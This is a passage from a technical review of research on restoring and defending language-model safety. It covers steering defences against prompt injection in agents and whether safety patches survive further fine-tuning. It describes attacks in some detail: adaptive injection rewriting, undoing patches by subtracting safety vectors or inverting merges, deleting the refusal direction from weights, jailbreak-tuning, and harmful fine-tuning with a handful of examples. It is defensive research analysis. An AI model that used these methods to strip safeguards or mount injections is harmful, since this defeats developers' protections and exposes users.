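The most extensive adaptive tests of steering concern prompt injection against AI agents. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, looks for a direction that separates cases where the model follows a hidden instruction from cases where it ignores one. The defence then pushes the activations away from that direction:

h' = ‖h‖ × (h − cd) / ‖h − cd‖.

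Here h is the activation, d is the direction and c is the strength. The scaling keeps the activation's length unchanged, so the edit only rotates it. CounterSteer applies the edit to all tokens in tool output, such as a fetched page, and to no other tokens.

A constant push is practical here because it is never applied to the user's own request. A refusal patch can't separate its inputs that way, since harmful and harmless requests both come from the user. CounterSteer is therefore evidence about whether steering can survive an adaptive attacker, but it doesn't show how well a refusal patch would do. It is also one of the few tests on models above 14 billion parameters.

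The broadest test used AutoDojo, an attacker that rewrites each injection over several rounds against the live, defended agent. After six rounds, its success rates were as follows.

| Model | Undefended | CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.0% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7% | 30.7% |

Vulnerability fell by about three quarters in the first two models, while ordinary task performance fell by around 6%. In Llama, vulnerability fell by less than a fifth. Russinovich notes that Llama completes so few of the ordinary tasks that its results are a poor way to compare defences. Still, Llama gained the least protection, and it is the only model in this table in the size range that most patch research studies.

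Six rounds of rewriting the injections raised the attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b by only 2.8 points, from 14.7% for the four starting versions. Many of the remaining successes came from false content such as a fake item on a bill. The agent's job is to pay what the bill lists, so the fake item works without an injected instruction that the steering could suppress.

AutoDojo searches against the defence but wasn't designed around it. Russinovich also ran attacks designed specifically for this defence. In one, the attacker knew the exact vector and strength and could compute gradients through the steered model. It succeeded in 2 of 52 cases, with an interval from 1% to 13%. But the search may have been weak, because on the undefended model the same optimised text succeeded in 22 cases, compared with 26 for ordinary injections. A second attack exploited the steering formula by trying to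 make h longer, so that the same push would turn it by a smaller angle. Artificially lengthening h by 25% was enough to make attacks succeed again, but no usable text lengthened it by more than about 1%.

Russinovich found CounterSteer's main weakness with a much simpler test, trying a grid of different wordings on 18 examples of each kind of attack and counting an example as broken if any wording worked. CounterSteer mostly held against attempts to make the agent call a tool the user hadn't asked for, with 3 examples broken. But 13 were broken when the goal was to make the agent use an attacker's value in a call it was right to make, compared with all 18 without CounterSteer. The steering had cut the success rate of a single attempt from 71% to 30%, which is a real improvement but gives little protection against an attacker who can try 24 wordings.

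The most effective attack wordings were bland corrections, but Russinovich had fitted the direction to injections that claim authority. The direction worked against the type of injection it was fitted to but missed a related type, much as SubSafe-Merge failed to restore refusals lost through ordinary training. SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model, failed on only 1 of the 18 examples in the same test, but its training had included similar wordings.

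The grid is closer to a set of fixed templates than to an adaptive search, because its wordings come from a prepared list. Russinovich's largest test is also closer to fixed templates, since it replayed 2,052 attacks that people had written for a public competition. They succeeded 128 times against undefended gpt-oss-20b and never against CounterSteer. However, the competitors had written them for other systems, and only about 14% of successful texts carried over even between the competition's own models. Despite its size, the smaller test, with 13 failures in 18, is better evidence about an attacker who can keep trying.

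### Other ways steering can fail

A later attack study also defeated AdaSteer, another steering defence.

Steering for harmless aims can raise the risk of jailbreaks too. In the toy model of refusal, for example, a safety push brought a harmful prompt's score to 3, and the model refused anything that scored at least 2. A second vector, added to change the model's writing style, might happen to point slightly away from refusal and lower every score by 1.5. The harmful prompt would then score 1.5, and the model would answer it even though the safety patch is unchanged. A developer who tested the patch on its own would need to retest it with every other steering vector in place.

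## Does restored safety survive further changes to the weights?

Anyone who holds a patched model's weights can change them again. An owner may fine-tune the model on another harmless task, and an attacker may fine-tune it on harmful answers. It is also possible to remove the refusal direction or switch off the steering without any training, and patches offer almost no protection against either. It is less clear how well patches survive further fine-tuning, because a literature search found no experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety, patched it without training and then fine-tuned it again. The evidence is indirect and comes from models whose safety had not been weakened first, or from repairs that involved training.

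### Undoing a patch with the arithmetic that made it

Most weight patches are as easy to reverse as to apply. If an owner computed P = F + γS, then P − γS = F. In the toy model of safety and skill, (1, 0.8) − 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0.3, 0.8), which is the weakened model again. An attacker can also subtract more than the owner added. Subtracting the whole of S gives (0, 0.8), which removes all the safety without reducing the skill.

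The attacker doesn't need the owner's copy of S. Like RESTA, *LSSF* (2026) gets its safety vector by making a safe model harmful and reversing the resulting change in the weights. Without the reversal, that change is a vector that removes safety. The paper notes that breaking safety this way is much easier than building it, because it takes only a small amount of toxic data. An attacker's vector won't match the owner's exactly, but a rough match may be enough.

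Averaging with the aligned original is reversible too. Solving M = (1 − λ)A + λF for F gives

F = (M − (1 − λ)A) / λ.

In the toy example, undoing the merge with λ = 0.5 turns the merged model (0.65, 0.4) back into (0.3, 0.8). The original A is usually public, and an attacker who doesn't know λ can try several values. The weakened model is often public too, so the attacker doesn't need to recover it.

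The refusals of a model patched with Safe LoRA or SubSafe-Merge are largely those of the aligned original, and subtraction removes those as well. An attacker therefore has no particular need for the weakened model, which nobody can rebuild from the patched weights because projection discards information.

Ordinary aligned models are just as exposed, as Ma and colleagues showed by removing a refusal direction from the original Qwen. A patch could therefore restore all of the original model's weight depth and still not stop an attacker who has the weights.

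### Steering depends on who runs the code

AlphaSteer, BarrierSteer and CAST protect a model only while their extra code is running, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports the same limitation for the checks it makes partway through an answer, and recommends them for servers and hosted services, where the operator controls the code.

On a server, steering can stay in place when the weights change, as long as its detector or vector still works on the changed model. There is good evidence that detectors do. *Any-Depth Alignment* fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca's everyday instructions and then prefilled its answers with 100 harmful tokens. After 1,000 training steps, the probe still stopped more than 99% of the answers. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it stopped about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2. The probe could still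 detect harm in the model's activations even when the model had largely stopped refusing.

For refusal directions there is a smaller piece of evidence. Chhabra and colleagues propose a patch called SPECTRA, which takes the refusal direction r from the aligned original and writes it into one layer of the fine-tuned model:

W' = W + α r rᵀ Π W.

W is a weight matrix that produces the layer's output, α is the strength, and Π keeps only the part of the output that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts. If the layer used to output h, it now outputs

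h' = h + βr, where β = α rᵀΠh.

This steers the model with a strength that depends on the prompt, but it needs no extra code. Chhabra and colleagues tried a simpler version, without Π, on a medical model derived from Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG, a gradient-search attack, succeeded 31% of the time before the patch and 4% after it. When they used the medical model's own refusal direction in the same layer, GCG succeeded 25% of the time. A direction computed before fine-tuning can therefore still work afterwards, and in this one model it worked better than one computed after it.

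Writing the steering into the weights prevents a user from switching it off but not from removing it. Everything SPECTRA adds to the output points along r. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. Multiplying the weights by I − r̂r̂ᵀ deletes whatever the layer outputs in that direction, and since this matrix turns r into zero,

(I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W' = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W.

The result does not depend on the strength α, so a stronger patch is no harder to remove. The same step also deletes any refusal signal the layer already produced along r, so the model may end up less safe than before it was patched.

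### When the owner fine-tunes again

A perfect patch restores the toy model's safety to 1. If the next round of fine-tuning does the same damage as the first, safety falls to 0.3 again. In this model, a repair adds no protection beyond what the original had, so a well-patched model can be expected to lose safety about as fast as the original did.

A patch can build a reserve if it overshoots. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, come closest to a direct test of a training-free patch under later fine-tuning. They trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B for safety themselves, using 65,600 preference examples, and then strengthened the result:

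W_LoX = W_pretrained + ΔW + α Proj_k(ΔW).

ΔW is the change that safety training made to a weight matrix, and Proj_k keeps the part of that change along its k strongest output directions. With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the change along those six directions becomes 2.25 times as strong as it was after training. If the toy's safety number grew in the same proportion, it would be 2.25 before fine-tuning and 1.55 after losing 0.7.

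The next table gives ASR on 100 harmful prompts after fine-tuning. The last column shows a different defence, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | No defence | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |
| Ten examples that recast the model as wholly obedient | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |

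LoX barely reduced the model's skill. Accuracy on mathematics was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it, and helpfulness after fine-tuning on Dolly was slightly higher with LoX. The safety gains on Dolly and Alpaca are far too large to be chance. The model's owner doesn't have to do anything during fine-tuning.

But Perin and colleagues strengthened a model whose safety was still intact, and its safety training was light by commercial standards. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, ASR after fine-tuning on mathematics was lower for a model with more safety training, at 15% with 65,600 preference examples compared with 33% with 22,500. A vendor's chat model might therefore gain less from LoX. The same extrapolation might also work on a weakened model, since a safety vector with a large γ does something similar, but too large a γ could damage the model's other abilities.

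Models that seem equally safe on plain requests can differ greatly in how well that safety survives further fine-tuning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) added safety to Llama 3 8B by late fine-tuning guided by probes. It then fine-tuned the resulting models on 400 harmless conversations and scored their answers to 40 harmful prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 1. All four probe-trained models lost their safety. One model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

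If a patch moves the weights nearly all the way back to the aligned original, as Safe LoRA often does, the restored safety should last as well as the original's. Safety restored by adding a small vector might behave more like the late fine-tuning and disappear just as quickly. A static test run right after the repair couldn't distinguish these two cases.

More thorough safety training seems to slow the loss of safety during fine-tuning. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* further trained four aligned chat models against tokens favoured by the base model, then fine-tuned them on Dolly. The table shows the share of plain harmful requests that the models answered harmfully after fine-tuning.

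| Model | Ordinary chat model, then Dolly | With extra safety training, then Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7% | 4.7% |

The extra training at least halved the damage in three of the models and nearly halved it in Qwen2.5. Recovery training matched it on Llama-2, where both ended at 4.4%.

*Any-Depth Alignment* found that recovery training held up much worse. With 100 harmful tokens prefilled, a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused about 90% of requests. After only 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, it refused about 10%. The Llama-2 experiment used a different model and different fine-tuning data, but the difference in results more likely comes from the test. Llama-2 was given plain requests, whereas Gemma-2 had to stop partway through a harmful answer. If so, harmless fine-tuning can remove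 the trained ability to stop partway long before it affects refusals of plain requests. An owner who tests a patched model only with plain requests after each update would miss this loss.

### Repairing the same model several times

A training-free patch takes seconds or minutes to apply, so a model's owner could reapply it after every round of fine-tuning. The nearest evidence on repeated repair comes from *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, in which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) alternated harmful fine-tuning and safety training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five rounds. They used ORPO, a form of preference training, for both and tested each version on 1,900 unsafe questions.

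Harmful training and safety training both leave traces that the next round doesn't fully erase. Each round of harmful training produced a somewhat less unsafe model than the last, and each round of safety training left somewhat more unsafe behaviour. The model's general abilities also declined modestly. The team suspects that the figures would eventually level off.

Repeated patching could restore measured safety each time while unmeasured safety keeps falling. In the toy model with a third, unmeasured axis of safety, fine-tuning lowers the first number from 1 to 0.3 and the third from 1 to 0.4, and the safety vector restores only the first. After a second round of the same damage and repair, the first number is again 1, but the third is −0.2.

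Safety repairs can also harm a model that doesn't need them. In the same study, Gemma-2-9B resisted most of the attempts to make it unsafe. Zhang and colleagues then gave those largely undamaged models safety training, and three of the six training methods made them less safe. RESTA had a similar effect on Wu and colleagues' medical model, which had lost little safety before the patch.

### Random changes to the weights

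Owners also change weights without training, for example by storing a model at lower precision to save memory. The closest laboratory test to this adds random changes of increasing size to the weights and measures the attack success rate (ASR) at each step. The VISAGE score is the average safety margin over many random directions in such a test. A higher score means that the model stays safe under larger random changes to its weights.

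Bach and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on Dolly. The table also shows each model's rate of harmful answers before any random change.

| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned with | Harmful answers at the start | VISAGE score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware repair afterwards | 1.5% | 56.1 |

Part of the gap between 21.1 and 56.1 must come from the starting points, because the score averages safety margin and a model that is already unsafe has less of it. That can't explain the difference between SaLoRA and the curvature-aware repair, because the two models started out almost equally safe. The repair evidently left the model in a wider safe region. But it uses gradients, so the result isn't direct evidence about training-free patches. Bach and colleagues also give no score for the original aligned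 model, so we can't calculate what share of it was recovered.

Random changes to the weights are a mild test because, in a space with 7 billion dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/84,000 with any particular direction, such as the one that removes refusals. A good VISAGE score is reassuring evidence that safety will survive accidental changes such as rounding errors, but weak evidence that it will survive an attack or even ordinary fine-tuning. Both move the weights in directions that are far from random.

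### When an attacker fine-tunes on harmful data

An attacker can deliberately remove a model's safety by fine-tuning it on very little data. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, thirteen harmful examples, one for each category of unsafe question, were enough to seriously compromise Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. As Perin and colleagues point out, an attacker has no reason to repair the model afterwards. Only safeguards already in the model when the attacker downloads it can therefore protect against this attack.

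After training on 100 harmful examples, ASR was 9% with LoX, compared with 63% without it. After training on the ten examples about obedience, ASR with LoX was still 42.3%. These figures come from fixed training recipes, but a real attacker can try many. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and searched for effective settings for each pair of model and attack. Defences built in during safety training largely failed. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which teaches the model to comply with jailbreak prompts.

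Researchers designed the defences TAR and SEAM specifically for this attacker. Both require substantial training, so they show roughly what is possible with much more effort than a patch takes. TAR repeatedly simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the model would still refuse afterwards. SEAM arranges the weights so that a training step towards harmful answers also reduces general competence, which means an attacker who fine-tunes the model to give such answers should ruin it.

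Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, fine-tuned protected and unprotected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful data. The attack success rate reached 76.6% on the unprotected model, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. TAR lowered the rate substantially, but the model still gave harmful answers to about half of the requests.

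### Removing the refusal direction

That study focuses on an attack that involves no fine-tuning. The attacker computes a refusal direction from the model's activations and deletes it from the weights of one layer. The team tried three strengths at each of the model's 32 layers, producing 96 altered models. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the 96 gave a harmful answer. The table shows results on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions.

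| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No attack | Best of 96 attempts | One attempt, chosen at random | One attempt, chosen on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 85% | not reported | not reported |
| With SEAM | 2% | 73% | 4% | 58% |
| With TAR | 5% | 26% | 5% | 6% |

Counting a request as broken if any of 96 attempts succeeds affects the two defences very differently. If every attempt on SEAM had an independent 4% chance of success, 96 attempts would break 98% of requests. The actual figure is 73%, because a few settings produce most of the successes. An attacker who finds the best setting on other prompts can break 58% of new requests in a single attempt, so the 73% reflects a serious and practical weakness.

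TAR's 26% comes mostly from counting a request as broken if any of the 96 attacked versions broke it. The best single attack setting broke 6% of requests, compared with 5% for no attack. The 26% is still relevant because an attacker could run all 96 versions and look for a useful answer. But the judge's mistakes also add up across versions. If its errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per attempt would by itself produce an apparent ASR of 25%.

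Other figures in the paper make TAR look weaker. In a separate experiment with the same model and benchmark, removal succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, 98% against SEAM and 99% against the ordinary model. On another benchmark, the best-of-96 figure for TAR is 33% in one part of the paper and 77% in another. TAR seems to resist removal better than SEAM, but it is unclear by how much. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test to 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the ordinary model. The TAR model may therefore have avoided some harm only because it had become less capable.

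Combining attacks can also make them more effective. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, prefilling alone succeeded on 20% of requests and removing the direction alone succeeded on 41%, while using both succeeded on 80%. The abstract of a conference version, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, concludes that such defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". That is fair to SEAM, but TAR did provide somewhat deeper protection against fine-tuning, though not enough to rely on.

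Kuo and colleagues also tried training models to resist removal of the refusal direction. Their method, ART, removes the direction during training and teaches the model to stay safe without it. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART lowered the removal attack's success rate from 99% to 65% but did not protect against harmful fine-tuning. When ART was added to TAR, the attack success rate was 67% for removal and 43% for fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, ART alone raised refusals of harmless instructions from zero to 11%.

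### Varied refusals are harder to remove

Refusals may be easy to delete partly because they all begin alike. Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that when every example refusal starts with the same word, training pushes the activations for every harmful prompt in nearly the same direction, so one vector captures most of the effect.

Stable rank measures roughly how many directions a set of vectors really uses. For the first words of a set of refusals, it works out as

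stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first word).

The result is 1 if all the refusals begin with "I" and 16 if they have 16 equally common openings. The activations of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, had a stable rank of about 1 to 3 across 60 harmful prompts, so its refusals were highly concentrated.

Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and stopped each run once the model refused about 60% of the questions. The more varied the openings, the higher the stable rank of the activations and the fewer refusals the model lost when Labunets removed its refusal direction. Labunets tested one small model against an attacker who removes only one direction, and thinks variety alone is unlikely to be a complete defence.

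The finding is a problem for patches because Llama-2-7B-Chat, the source of many of the safety vectors in this literature, nearly always refuses with one of two stock phrases. A vector copied from such a model probably copies the concentration too, and SPECTRA puts its entire repair along a single direction. Merging in a safe model trained on varied refusals might make the result harder to undo, but this is untested.

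## Does a patch restore the recognition of harm or only refusal?

Most of the evidence suggests that a model that stops refusing after fine-tuning keeps much of its ability to recognise harmful requests, but that this recognition has less effect on its answers. This helps explain why very small repairs can bring refusals back. A small repair may not reconnect refusal to recognition, however, because one that only made refusal words more likely could do nearly as well on plainly worded harmful requests as one that restored the connection.

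### Two ways to lose a refusal

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is

refusal score = w × d + c,

where d is the strength of the harm signal in its activations, w is the strength of the link from that signal to refusal, and c is a constant tendency to refuse anything. The model refuses if the score is at least 2. In the aligned original, w is 4 and c is 0, so a plain harmful request with d = 1 scores 4.

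If fine-tuning either erases three quarters of the harm signal or leaves the signal alone and cuts w, the weight linking it to refusal, from 4 to 1, the score falls to 1 and the model answers. Every other request also gets the same score in both cases, so refusal counts can't show whether fine-tuning weakened the model's recognition of harm or the link between recognition and refusal.

The difference matters because the two faults call for opposite remedies, according to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. If the model no longer recognizes harm, it needs more or better safety data, while if it recognizes harm but doesn't refuse, the step that turns recognition into refusal needs repair. The paper tried to tell the two faults apart with a probe but withdrew the attempt because the probe didn't meet the paper's own standard.

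If fine-tuning erases the model's recognition of harm, a repair should have to teach it about each kind of harm again, and monitors that read its activations should fail. If fine-tuning breaks the link between recognition and refusal, a few refusals on one topic should restore refusals on others, and the monitors should keep working. But the repaired link would be as easy to break as the original, and disguised requests would still succeed whenever the disguise kept the model from recognizing the harm.

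### Recognition and refusal are separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction that differs from the refusal direction. They compute the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and the refusal direction at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. Activations at that later position group by whether the model will refuse.

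Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses a test in which the two should have opposite effects. It adds a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and has the model reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". This is strong evidence that the direction carries a judgement about harm, because the reply moved away from "No", a refusal word. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No", which is weaker evidence that the judgement stayed the same, since a push towards refusal words would also produce "No".

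The recognition seems to come mostly from pretraining. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the pretrained models, and later training didn't systematically improve this. In all 18 pairs of models, however, later training made the feed-forward steps favour refusal words more strongly on harmful prompts. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of this effect before the later training and 64% after it. Fine-tuning therefore only has to disturb a step that safety training strengthened to break the link between recognition and refusal, whereas to erase recognition it would have to damage something the model learned from a huge amount of text.

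A model can also recognize harm too late. *HARC* found that successful PAIR prompts suppressed the harm signal while the model read the request, but the signal was strong again once the harmful answer had begun. HARC trains the harm and refusal signals to rise together both in the prompt and during the answer, which cut average ASR on Llama-3.1-8B by more than three quarters. A patch that repaired the link between the two signals only at the prompt would miss these attacks.

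### What 100 harmless examples changed

Guo and colleagues make the most detailed case for a broken link between recognizing harm and refusing, which they call a routing failure. They gave copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until the copies answered none of the harmful test prompts. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate (ASR) rose to 85.7% in the Llama copy trained on 256 safety examples and 59.6% in the one trained on about 10,000. Even harmless examples chosen because their gradients conflicted least with safety raised ASR above 52%.

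They argue that safety was damaged far more than knowledge. The Qwen results support this well. In the copy with 256 safety examples, ASR rose from zero to 72.4% while the general knowledge score fell by only three points. The matching Llama copy is weaker support because its knowledge score fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. Guessing would score about 25% on this test, so the model lost about a third of its score above chance.

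To find out what happened inside Llama, the team used the logit lens. This method treats the activation at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and converts it into a score for every possible next token. At each layer they computed

margin = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word).

Before the harmless fine-tuning, refusal words overtook compliance words in the late layers. Afterwards, refusal words still rose in score through the middle and late layers, but compliance words rose earlier and further, so refusal words never overtook them. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning overrode the refusal signal without erasing it. But the lens measures support for words such as "sorry", not recognition of harm. Guo and colleagues applied it to harmful prompts, so the result doesn't show whether refusal words would have risen just as much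 on harmless ones.

They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one model into another while both process the same prompt. They measured

effect = (margin after the copy − recipient's margin) / (donor's margin − recipient's margin),

which is 0 if the copy changes nothing and 1 if it transfers the whole difference. Copying the safe model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the margin. The reverse copy made the safe model's margin negative.

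This result does not justify Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the final layer causes the change. After the final layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it into token scores, so copying that activation replaces almost the entire computation and should have an effect near 100% wherever the damage is. The smaller effect of copying at earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that the fine-tuned later layers can override a healthy signal. But the team replaced the activation at only one token position, so the later layers could still draw on damaged activations at all the others.

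Their measurements of the weights have a similar problem. In the last layer, the sensitivity of refusals to small weight changes grew 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They calculate sensitivity from the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which tends to be larger when the refusal is unlikely. A model that has stopped refusing would therefore appear more sensitive whatever caused the change.

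### How much recognition survives

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested recognition of harm more directly. They trained a probe to detect harmful prompts on each of six aligned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, then applied it unchanged after fine-tuning the model on 100 harmful examples. The probe still scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model, layer and run. Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of their harmfulness.

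However, the scores in Lee and colleagues' tests had shifted as a group, so the probe often performed poorly at its original threshold, classifying at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 cases. Little of the surviving recognition comes from safety training, either. On the same pairwise measure, three pretrained models with no safety training reached 91% to 94%, and a classifier that only counted words reached about 84%.

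Lee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that breaking the link between recognizing harm and refusing is enough to stop refusals. They froze the first 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and trained the rest on harmful examples. The training could not change what the frozen layers computed from a prompt, including any recognition of harm, but the refusal rate still fell from more than 90% to at most 1%.

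Where the link is weakest seems to depend on which layers the fine-tuning changes. When Lee and colleagues let the harmful training change every layer, they could restore refusals by copying in the original model's complete state around layer 15. The fine-tuned upper layers could therefore still produce refusals when given that state. When the team repeated the training with the lower 18 layers frozen, they had to copy the state at layer 27 or 28 to restore refusals. Guo and colleagues' focus on the last layer may therefore describe their kind of fine-tuning better than fine-tuning in general.

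Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's recognition of harm. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples and found that the harm signal stayed clear in the middle layers but faded sharply after layer 19. Training the model instead on ten examples that recast it as wholly obedient made it about as harmful but left the signal almost unchanged.

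Some of that fading may be an artefact of the probe. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning rotated the directions related to harm by an average of 54 degrees. A probe fixed to the old direction would pick up only about 58% of the signal, even if the signal were still at full strength.

Probes can also make a model seem better at recognizing harm than it is, because they may detect the wording of a request instead of its harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained a probe that scored 99.6% on prompts like its training data but only about 30% on harmful prompts from two other collections. A probe that still works after fine-tuning is therefore better evidence of recognition if it also works on new kinds of request.

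### Repairs that need almost nothing

If a model still recognizes harm after fine-tuning, a little training should be enough to restore its refusals. Guo and colleagues' results fit this prediction. They used ten safety examples to undo fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 to undo fine-tuning on 5,000.

They also restored some refusals without changing any weights, by forcing every answer to begin with an apology. ASR fell from 85.70% to 34.85% in the Llama copy with 256 safety examples and from 59.60% to 2.12% in the one with 10,000. They reason that an apology adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must already have had it. But a forced apology also worked on the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, so the result may only show that models tend to finish the kind of answer they have started. However, Leong and colleagues' two attacked models both struggled to keep to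 a forced refusal, and the obedient one almost always went on to produce harmful content.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models by training them on a single refusal, repeated ten times. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests.

| Model | Aligned original | After 100 harmful examples | After the one-example repair |
|---|---|---|---|
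| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The method also worked on GPT-4.1, whose ASR had risen to 12.4% after training on database queries. However, OpenAI's service required at least ten examples. These repairs use gradients, so they are only indirect evidence about training-free patches.

A single example of refusal can't teach a model what fraud, malware and physical harm have in common. The repaired models also weren't refusing everything, because their scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. They must therefore have used a distinction they could already make between harmful requests and ordinary ones. But the ordinary tasks were database queries and school mathematics, which look nothing like harmful requests, so even a crude distinction would have been enough. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would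 have been a harder test.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by showing that training on different refusals changes the weights in nearly the same way. The main directions of the gradient from one general refusal overlapped with those from 256 refusals by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the repair of a shared link, but it also fits the simpler explanation that most refusals begin with similar words and training makes those words more likely. When the team turned the repair into a weight edit of adjustable strength, too strong an edit made the model reject harmless requests.

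### Dormant safety and stable losses

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) looked for suppressed safety in reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. An 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 33% of requests on one benchmark and 29% on another. The best of three safety prompts cut these rates to 17% and 1%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88% to 77%.

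Because of this trade-off, the team suspected that reasoning was masking safety. They scored each weight by its absolute size times the size of its input, then removed the weights that scored high on reasoning problems but not on safety data. This clearly reduced harmful answers, whereas removing a random 20% of weights had little effect. The pruned model may have become safer partly because it was less able to work out a harmful answer. To keep the reasoning, the team trained small adapters that made the full model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned model.

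Li and colleagues say that pruning reactivated the original safety mechanisms, but they also note that the R1 models do not descend from safety-trained ones. Whatever the pruning uncovered must therefore have come from pretraining or the reasoning data. This makes the result better evidence that models have some ability to recognize harm without safety training than that safety training persists after it appears lost.

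Bach and colleagues found high correlations between losses on harmful texts before and after fine-tuning, but this is weaker evidence. The correlation would still be 1 if fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful text by the same large amount. In Llama-3-8B the average loss on these texts fell from 8.54 to 8.09, which makes each token about 1.6 times as probable on average. Even nearly identical losses don't show whether a model recognises the texts as harmful.

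### A merge that kept refusals and lost the labels

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) found that merging two models preserved refusal but not an explicit form of harm recognition. The team fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, to grade medical prompts into four levels of harm and another to refuse jailbreaks, then merged the two with equal weights, using four standard methods.

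| Model | Harm levels graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

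The two task vectors were almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.011), so overall they didn't oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as large as the grading vector in each layer, partly because the refusal data contained 262,000 examples and the grading data about 9,000. TIES and DARE-TIES favour larger changes, so where the two vectors pushed a weight in opposite directions, the merged change followed the refusal vector 73.5% of the time.

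The vector's size isn't the whole explanation. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the merges with a refusal model trained on only 9,000 examples, and the merged models from three of the four methods still graded at most 10.5% of prompts correctly. The DARE-TIES model reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate on jailbreaks fell to 29.2%. The smaller dataset had also produced a weaker refusal model, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the vector's size from the effect of how strongly the model refuses.

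The study measures whether a model reports a grade, not whether its activations distinguish harm. Guessing among four levels would score about 25%, but the model scored 0.3% before any fine-tuning, presumably because it wasn't producing grades. A merged model that refuses a harmful medical prompt also fails to grade it.

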